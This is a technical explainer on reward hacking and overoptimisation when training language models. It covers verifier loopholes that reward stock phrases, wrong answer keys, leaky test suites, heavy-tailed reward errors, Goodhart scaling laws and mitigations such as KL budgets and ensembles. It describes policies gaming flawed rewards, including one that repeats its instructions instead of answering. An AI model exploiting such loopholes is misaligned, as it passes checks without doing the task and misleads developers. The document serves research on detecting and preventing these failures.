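If one of four responses to a problem is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. A pattern that appears in the right response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.58, compared with −0.58 for a pattern that appears only in two wrong responses.

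They tested about 60 three-word phrases in separate runs of up to 300 steps. In each, the checker accepted any answer that contained the phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs with OLMo3-7B show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
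| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and limited how much the policy learned. The other two were about equally bad signs, but only the more common one destroyed learning. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, so the policy earned the false reward less often, and the phrase disappeared as correct answers became more common. A developer could calculate a pattern's conditional advantage and frequency before training, but only if they already suspected the pattern and had an exact checker.

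The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in training, so the checker that ruined the other two models did not harm it. With the "Certainly" checker, however, its performance levelled off well below that of the untuned base model.

A less reliable loophole can be much less harmful. When the checker accepted wrong answers with "python" only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally, probably because trying to solve the problem earns more reward on average than using the keyword once the policy is accurate enough.

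Using the exact checker at every tenth step also helped, and was enough to make most runs that would have plateaued learn late instead. Preventing the "python" collapse took an exact check at every second step. In most cases the keyword remained in the answers, alongside correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and provided no training signal, so nearly all the learning came from the steps that used the exact checker.

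The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 250-step run with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they all come from one arithmetic task. The researchers designed the errors in that task, and most of the errors applied to every problem.

### The dispute over wrong answer keys

A mathematics verifier can also err because its answer key is wrong. If the right answer is 12 and the key has 5, the verifier rejects every right response and accepts only those that answer 5. For that problem m = 1, so J = 1 − f − 1 = −f, and training makes the answer 5 more likely. Suppose half the keys are wrong, and one in ten wrong responses on those problems matches the key. If right and wrong responses are equally common on every problem, the overall J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.45, even though training makes a wrong answer more likely on half the problems.

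*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that models can improve a great deal even when every key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) summarises the result as a gain of up to 24 points on MATH-500, within 5 points of training on correct keys. Shao and colleagues also found large gains from random rewards, which Zhang attributes to a bias in GRPO's clipping rule.

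Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so without clipping the average update would be zero. Suppose clipping stops updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has risen to 1.2 times or fallen to 0.8 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit but not the upper one, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping therefore blocks some of its decreases and none of its increases, so the policy favours what it already preferred even more strongly. If its preferred line of reasoning is usually right, accuracy rises. Favouring the likeliest tokens can raise accuracy a lot. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6 per cent of Egashira and colleagues' problems with ordinary sampling, and 53.3 per cent with a lower sampling temperature, which favours those tokens.

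Shao and colleagues had collected their wrong keys from answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these keys at random and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one; in other cases the checker had missed a different way of writing the same answer. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the keys with these lists and removed 16.4 per cent as right. The true share may be higher, since 8 in 20 gives a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 61 per cent. But when they checked 100 of the judging model's decisions by hand at the end, they found no errors.

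They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 remaining problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC. A reward that only checked whether the response had an answer in a box did as well as the wrong keys or better. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong keys was still more accurate than the untrained model. With several attempts, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

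The wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, so they were easy for it to match. It earned about two and a half times as much reward in training as it did with correct keys, and its responses became less varied. Its answers to AIME problems shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens to 932.

Random keys did more damage. When each key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Nearly all the responses that could earn a reward were wrong answers that happened to match the key, and group normalisation gives the only passing response in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87.

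### Whether better algorithms can repair wrong keys

Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO with half the keys wrong, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true noise rate. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

The forward correction could hardly have worked here, because it changes the reward by the same amount on every problem. Correcting for a wrong key means reversing the reward on that problem alone, which requires knowing which keys are wrong. The test of two other alternatives, which change the clipping rule, is less informative because Zhu and Kang make only one update from each batch. At that update the policy is still the one that generated the responses, so there is almost nothing to clip.

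Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes, using BIRD, a data set of questions with matching SQL database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples and corrected 372, or 62 per cent. Five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently improve scores, which remained 5.1 to 16.3 points below those from training on the corrected examples.

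### Why the studies disagree

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion for some models. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 2,048 problems, after removing any that the model always or never solved in 16 attempts. They replaced some of the answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30 per cent of keys wrong, most results stayed close to those with correct keys. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50 per cent were wrong.

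The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Rahman and colleagues stress that Qwen still improves on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang stress that it does worse than when trained on correct keys, and these can both be true. With 10 per cent of keys wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points, which would be hard to see on a training curve.

The right answers among the "wrong" keys explain some of Shao and colleagues' result, but probably not all of it. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10 per cent of keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. If the loss grew at a steady rate, making 16.4 per cent of the keys right would recover about 1.5 points, which is less than the gap of about 4 points between the two studies' results on MATH-500.

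The same flaw could affect Rahman and colleagues' keys, because they counted an answer as wrong if a rule-based checker rejected it and describe no further check. But even if 16.4 per cent of the replaced keys were right, 59 per cent of all keys would still be wrong in the setting meant to have 70 per cent. The flaw therefore cannot explain why Qwen tolerated so many errors. The source of the wrong answers cannot explain it either, because both studies used the model's own mistakes.

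Training settings may matter more. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times as high and no KL penalty, so their policy could move more freely towards the wrong keys. With all keys wrong, accuracy peaked at around step 200 and then fell, whereas with correct keys it kept rising until about step 600. A comparison at step 200 would show a smaller loss than a later one. Neither study varied the learning rate or the penalty, so it is unknown how much these settings contributed to the difference.

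The results with random keys do not contradict Shao and colleagues' results with random rewards, because a random key rewards particular wrong answers, while a random reward favours no answer. Both later studies made a single update per batch, which removes the clipping bias that Zhang describes, so neither tested that explanation.

Models still differ when they are trained by the same procedure. With only eight training problems in mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B reached nearly its highest training reward after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302, but Llama improved much less on new problems. Llama's training reward was almost the same however many answer keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. In a language model's ratings, Llama's reasoning also supported its final answers less often, but these ratings covered only eight prompts at each checkpoint.

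Rahman and colleagues tested whether Llama's earlier training was responsible. They trained its base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. With 70 per cent of keys wrong, this version improved in reinforcement learning, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama did not. Training on the worked solutions alone was not enough with that many wrong keys, and training on the mathematical text and then on final solutions without the reasoning gave only modest gains. This is good evidence that a model's tolerance of wrong keys depends on what it has already learned. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and Kang used in their mathematics experiments, had already been trained heavily on mathematics, so less prepared models may lose more from wrong keys.

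### A leaky test suite in real use

Zhang compared MBPP's original tests with the larger suite, as described earlier, to find out whether the natural errors of a widely used test suite do similar harm. He *preregistered* the study's main tests, fixing the questions and the criteria for success before seeing the results. He trained five models with each suite on the same 250 tasks, then scored all of them on 292 new tasks using the larger suite's extra tests.

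The main question was whether the original tests reduced what the models learned by 1.5 points or more. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the first of three model families, the 0.20-point difference reported earlier has a 90 per cent interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The result met the preregistered criterion, but training had raised the scores by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.74 points would be over a third of the gain.

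Zhang estimated that 47.6 per cent of the rewarded programs in this family that failed the extra tests had real bugs, with an interval of 36 to 61 per cent. The other failures included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected, programs tested on invalid inputs and programs that ran out of time. His estimate was 68.8 per cent under his first set of rules and fell as he found more faults in the extra tests. The share was 45.4 per cent for a DeepSeek coding model and 62.8 per cent for a small Llama model, whose programs he had examined least thoroughly.

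A small audit predicted where these errors would occur. For each task, the untrained model wrote 16 programs, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the later share of false positives in training was 0.80, 0.81 and 0.70 in the three families. In the first family, false positives made up 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs on tasks that the audit had flagged and 2.1 per cent on the rest. A clean result for a single task is weaker evidence, because if only four of the 16 programs pass and all four are right, the true share of false positives could still be as high as 60 per cent.

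The share of false positives did not grow during training. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from untrained models gave the same wrong outputs at least as often as those from trained models on 9 of the 11 tasks Zhang checked. On the task with the most confirmed errors, the 55 wrong programs were all different. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made rather than causing new ones.

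This also helps explain why the damage was so much smaller than in the arithmetic experiments. Writing "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so every batch strengthened the habit. A wrong MBPP program earns a reward only on its own task, and Zhang found no trick that worked across tasks, so the errors, though persistent, had little in common that a policy could learn.

Some harm may still have occurred on the tasks with the weakest tests, but the evidence is inconclusive. On new tasks of this kind, models trained with the original tests did 1.60 points worse in the first family and 1.39 points better in the DeepSeek family.

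Zhang doubled training to 800 steps for the second and third families, with three seeds each, and again found no growth in false positives. The test could detect a rise as small as about 0.4 percentage points per 100 steps in the DeepSeek family, but in the Llama family the smallest detectable rise was about 1 point per 100 steps. The runs reused the same 250 training tasks, and all the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the results do not cover larger models or longer tasks.

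The errors were concentrated, which helps developers who train on such tasks. In the first family, 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false positives. Some of those 18 were included because the extra tests were faulty, so developers have to find out whether the suite or the extra tests are wrong before making repairs.

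## How far to optimise a noisy score

Even random error gives some responses higher scores than they deserve, and a system that favours high scores will favour those responses. The simplest such system is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. It involves no training, so its effects are easy to calculate.

### The optimiser's curse

In the running example, the true value has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. The highest of 16 scores is on average 3.95 above the mean, or 1.77 standard deviations. The reliability is 0.8, so the true value of that response averages 3.16 above the mean. The other 0.79 is favourable error. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average.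 Auctions have a similar *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth.

A larger error variance widens the gap:

| Responses n | Best score, error variance 1 | Its true value | Best score, error variance 4 | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.84 | 2.91 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 3.95 | 3.16 | 4.99 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 5.80 | 9.17 | 4.58 |

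As more samples are taken, the winning score overstates the true value by a larger amount, but the true value keeps rising. With errors like these, a developer who can take more samples should do so. Shrinking the winning score by the reliability gives an unbiased forecast of the true value.

The score does become a worse guide to the true value among the top-scoring responses. Its correlation with the true value is 0.89 over all responses but only 0.53 among the top 1 per cent, whose scores are much alike. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that for normally distributed V and X this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, even while the true value rises. They call this the benign form of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. A weak correlation among top responses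 therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has gone too far.

### When the error has a heavy tail

Now suppose that the scoring software also has a rare fault. It affects one response in 1,000, whatever its quality, and adds a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points. The true value of the best of n changes as follows:

| Responses n | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
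| 16 | 3.16 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 4.49 | 4.06 |
| 1,000 | 5.80 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 6.89 | about 0 |

The fault rarely matters with 16 responses, but with 10,000, about ten have a bonus and the one with the largest bonus wins, so the winner is no better than a random response.

The difference lies in the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Human heights are light-tailed, so if two people's heights add up to an unusually large total, both people are probably tall. Personal fortunes are heavy-tailed, so an unusually large combined fortune probably comes from one very rich person and one ordinary one. In the same way, a very high score with a heavy-tailed error probably comes from an ordinary response with an enormous error.

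*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems about this. They assume that the true value V and the error X are independent, and that a system accepts only responses with a score of at least t. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of accepted responses returns to the average of all responses as t grows. If instead the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and V has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

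### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty may not prevent the bad case when the score is heavy-tailed. For any target average score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying below that divergence.

To construct such a policy, pick a high score t and raise the share of responses that score above it to 10/t. Leave the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The average score rises by about 10 or more, because a share of 10/t now earns at least t. The KL cost depends on how rare those responses were. Suppose the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed one:

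| Score t | New share above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero. The policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy 99.99 per cent of the time, so its average true value can hardly differ from the reference policy's. If V is normal with a variance of 4, a KL divergence of 0.0024 allows that average to change by at most 0.14. The average score can rise without limit while the true value returns to its starting level, which is the *catastrophic Goodhart* of the paper's title.

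If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, the penalty works as intended. In the earlier formula for the best policy, the factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Under independence, exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of the responses' true values, which is the same as it would be with an error-free reward and the same β. In the running example, the average true value is 4/β and the average error is 1/β. At β = 1, the policy has an average true value of 4, an average score of 5 and a KL divergence of 2.5, of which 0.5 comes from raising the error. As β falls towards zero, the average true value grows without limit, which is Kwa and colleagues' theorem for light tails. With a heavy-tailed error, exp(X/β) has an infinite average, so no best policy exists at any β.

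Limiting the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on responses whose probability has risen many times over, closes this loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a limit also limits the score. The order-2 Rényi divergence is about 11.5 for the policy at t = 1,000 and about 16.1 for the one at t = 100,000, so the divergence increases as the trick gets more extreme.

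### Objections to the theorems

The theorem shows that these low-KL policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies and that training would more likely raise both the score and the KL divergence. A policy also has to produce a response before training can reinforce it, and in the table's last row the reference policy exceeds 100,000 once in 10¹⁵ responses.

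Many rewards are also bounded. A pass-or-fail verifier never gives more than 1, so its errors cannot have a heavy tail. The bound prevents a policy from gaining arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, but it does not prevent hacking. A policy that writes a stock phrase in 5 per cent of its responses can write it in all of them at a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0, and some verifiers in the previous section would reward it for doing so. Clipping an unbounded reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses if its reward were clipped.

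The more serious objection is that the reassuring theorems require the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which every error is light-tailed and averages zero at each true value. The true value, V, is normal with a variance of 1. Responses with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Nearly all very high scores then come from middling responses with large errors, because a response outside that range can score 6 only if its true value is 6. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of accepted responses tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because better responses within the middling range need smaller errors to reach the threshold, but they are right that the true value stops improving.

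Normal errors can even make optimisation harmful from the start. For a normally distributed pair with covariance c, each extra point of score brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2c}$$

points of true value on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than the error, which keeps this positive. Suppose instead that V has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4 and c is −1.5. The formula gives −0.25, so higher-scoring responses are worse on average. This could happen if whatever impresses the grader displaces substance.

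When the error has heavy tails, dependence between the error and the true value V can make a score harmful instead of useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak form of the law and the harmful case the strong form, and prove that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which V is never negative and averages 1, and large errors fall mostly on responses with a low V. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², responses that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x⁴, which is a lighter tail, the average is about 0.00000001. So a lighter tail is not always safer when the error depends on quality.

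### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution.

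They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored only about 2 points above average, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 and have a KL divergence of about 13. For the same KL divergence, a developer could take the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses.

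This is moderately good evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models. But a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and a sample of 30,000 would probably miss a fault that affects one response in a million. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The measurements also do not test independence, and experiments with trained policies suggest that independence often fails.

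### The curves of overoptimisation

The best-known of these experiments is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true objective. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these comparisons, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the gold reward.

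The gold reward rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

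With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about n = 147. At n = 22,000 the gold reward has dropped to 0.75, the same as at about n = 6. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models did better, and the formula's coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. Reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

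The optimiser's curse alone cannot explain the decline, because with independent normal errors the true value keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy moving away from the responses used to train the reward model. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that the error depends on the true value, since the tails they measured were light.

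Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should then help. If the coefficients stay the same in each round and distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. In the illustration, four rounds would add 1.9 at the old peak. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula must fail for large enough k because the predicted gain grows without limit. Their experiments also leave out any difference between the gold reward and what people want.

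### What later experiments changed

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the amount of preference data affects the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that true values are normal with standard deviation σ, that the reward model has learned from M comparisons and that the policy has a KL budget of K. They prove that the gain in true value is at most

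$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy close to a reference policy that cannot see the true values can only raise their average so far. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data say nothing about any other response. In the running example, a KL divergence of 1.84, the cost of the best of 16, allows a gain of at most 3.83. Best-of-16 sampling with the noisy score achieves 3.16.

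They tested how the best achievable gain grows with M. The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found the peak gold reward for each reward model over values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √log M, plus a constant, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, one based on √M explained 80.3 per cent, and a straight line explained 57.1 per cent.

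The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. The tests favour √log M over log M for the two larger models but do not distinguish between them for the smallest. The pattern was similar when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, although the fits were slightly worse. The number of prompts always increased with the number of comparisons, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses but trained no policies.

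The theory also predicts a plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues saw a decline. If a reward model made the best possible use of its comparisons, further optimisation would eventually stop helping, but on average it would do no harm. The harm comes from reward models that give confident but wrong scores to unfamiliar responses.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the decline with current models that judge short stories. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Some wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold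 judge. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

One policy with 4 billion parameters, trained against a reasoning judge of the same size, peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version's story to the later version's about 85 per cent of the time. At step 460, a policy trained against the same model without judge training had a rating of 542. A comparison at that step would suggest that training the judge had done harm, although the trained judge had produced a much better policy at the peak. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore not enough to decide how long to train against it. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on only 79 per cent of new story pairs, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

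### A fixed KL budget

The most common stopping rule is to train until the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence, or to set the KL penalty so that the policy settles there. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on whether a penalty had slowed it down. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

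To set the budget, a developer needs to know where the true value peaks for the reward model and optimisation method in use. The peak depends on how the error changes as the policy moves, so knowing the error variance is not enough to locate it. A budget found with best-of-n sampling does not carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, some of it on changes unrelated to the reward.

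A developer can use Aouad and colleagues' theory to adjust a budget when the amount of data changes. Their upper limit grows with log M, and the gain they can guarantee grows with half of log M. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify between 1.2 and 2.3 more units of KL divergence, whatever the value of p. A developer who has found that a budget of 6 is right with 10,000 comparisons might try 7 or 8 with 100,000. The experiments tested the size of the peak gain, not this rule, so the developer would need to check the new budget.

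If the budget is too small, a more accurate measure is still rising when training stops. If it is too large, that measure falls while the training reward rises. The training reward alone does not reveal either problem. A heavy tail shows up as a rising average score with an almost unchanged median and a small KL divergence. In that case, a tighter budget may not help, and the developer should read the highest-scoring responses to find the fault.

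### Stopping by the angle between rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that needs no measurements of the true value during training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle θ between two rewards' directions measures how much the rewards differ.

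A walker in a field wants to go as far north as possible, where north is the direction of the measured reward. The true reward rises fastest at 60 degrees east of north. At first the walker goes straight north, and each metre adds 0.5 to the true reward. Then a fence blocks the way, and the walker follows it north-west. Each metre now adds 0.71 to the measured reward but lowers the true reward by 0.26.

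The walker knows only that the true direction lies within θ of north. A step at an angle φ from north could lower the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The walker should therefore stop when the measured reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. Along the fence the gain is 0.71, so the walker stops if θ is 60 degrees, where the threshold is 0.87, but can safely continue if θ is 30 degrees, where it is 0.5. Implementations should follow the paper's corollary, because the published pseudocode reverses the inequality.

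This caution can sacrifice a lot of true reward. If the true direction were 60 degrees west of north, each metre along the fence would add 0.97 to the true reward, and following the rule would mean losing all of that gain. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. They recommend the rule where avoiding a decline is essential.

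The rule requires an upper limit on θ. In a one-step task with a fixed list of responses, cos θ is the correlation between the measured and true rewards when every response has equal weight. A correlation of 0.89, as in the running example, gives an angle of 27 degrees and a threshold of 0.45. But an audit samples the responses a policy tends to write, whereas this correlation gives equal weight to every possible text, including nonsense. The rule also requires knowing how often each action is taken in each situation, which nobody can list for a language model. For language models, the rule is more useful for explaining why a policy can improve for a long time and then get worse once it can no longer improve both rewards at once.

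If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee fails and the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. If θ is too high, training stops while the true reward is still rising. The developer can find out which has happened only by checking against the true reward.

### Choosing the number of samples

For best-of-n sampling, a developer can look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses. The winner's percentile then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With r(u) for the average true reward at percentile u, the best n satisfies

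$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

Suppose the highest scores all come from some trick, so that the true reward equals u up to the 95th percentile and is 0 above it. The winner's true reward then averages 0.45 with one response, peaks at 0.62 with four and falls to 0.39 with 16. Even if only the top 1 per cent of responses use the trick, the best n is still only 9 or 10.

For best-of-n, the curve has at most one turning point if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this holds for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in the top 0.01 per cent, and 0 elsewhere, the winner's average is 0.39 at n = 2, 0.005 at n = 50 and nearly 1 at n = 100,000. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation numerically, so it could settle on a low point instead of a peak.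 Plotting the whole curve avoids this mistake.

HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n responses at random, favouring higher scores. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading only for the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10 per cent higher than taking the top score. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. Tuning found the peak where the true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, but when a reward model was misleading at every strength, the best setting was to ignore it.

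The method needs an audited sample of responses with both scores. The highest percentiles matter most but have the fewest examples. With n = 100, 63 per cent of winners come from the top 1 per cent, but a random sample of 500 responses contains only about five from that range. It is therefore better to sample high scores more heavily and weight the results accordingly.

The developer can use the same sample to check the choice of n. If the winners among n responses have lower true values than the winners among n/2, n is too large. If their true values are clearly higher, a larger n may help. The developer should repeat the check after any change to the model or the reward, because either can change how the highest scores relate to true values.

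## Reward rules that allow for their own uncertainty

Stopping early gives up possible gains on all responses because some of the scores are wrong. A developer can instead lower the reward where it is most likely to be wrong. To do this, the developer needs a way to tell which scores are unreliable, and a simple one is to check how much several reward models disagree.

### Combining several reward models

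An *ensemble* is a set of reward models, often trained on the same preferences with different random seeds. Write R₁, …, R_k for the scores that k models give to one response, R̄ for their mean and s² for their variance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining them:

$$\bar R,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-c\,s^2.$$

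The constant c sets how much disagreement costs. Suppose three models score two responses, and c is 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 7 | 4.0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 3, 3.5, 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.42 |

The mean favours A because of one very high score. The other two rules favour B, which is the better choice if the 7 is a mistake.

Now suppose all three models add 2 points to any response with a list. Response C has no list and scores 3, 3.5 and 4. Response D is worse and would score 2, 2.5 and 3 without its list, but the list raises these scores to 4, 4.5 and 5. Both responses have the same variance and so the same penalty, and D wins by 1 point under every rule. The variance measures how much the models' errors differ, not how large they are.

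The penalty always lowers a score, whereas shrinkage raises scores that are below average. The penalised score gives the policy less reward for seeking out responses that only some of the models overrate, though it is not the best estimate of a response's value.

Taking the minimum can also be too cautious, because one model's mistaken low score is enough to reject an excellent response. The models also need a common zero point, which comparisons alone do not provide. One model may score every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, in which case the minimum is always that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty during reward model training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

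### What ensembles have achieved

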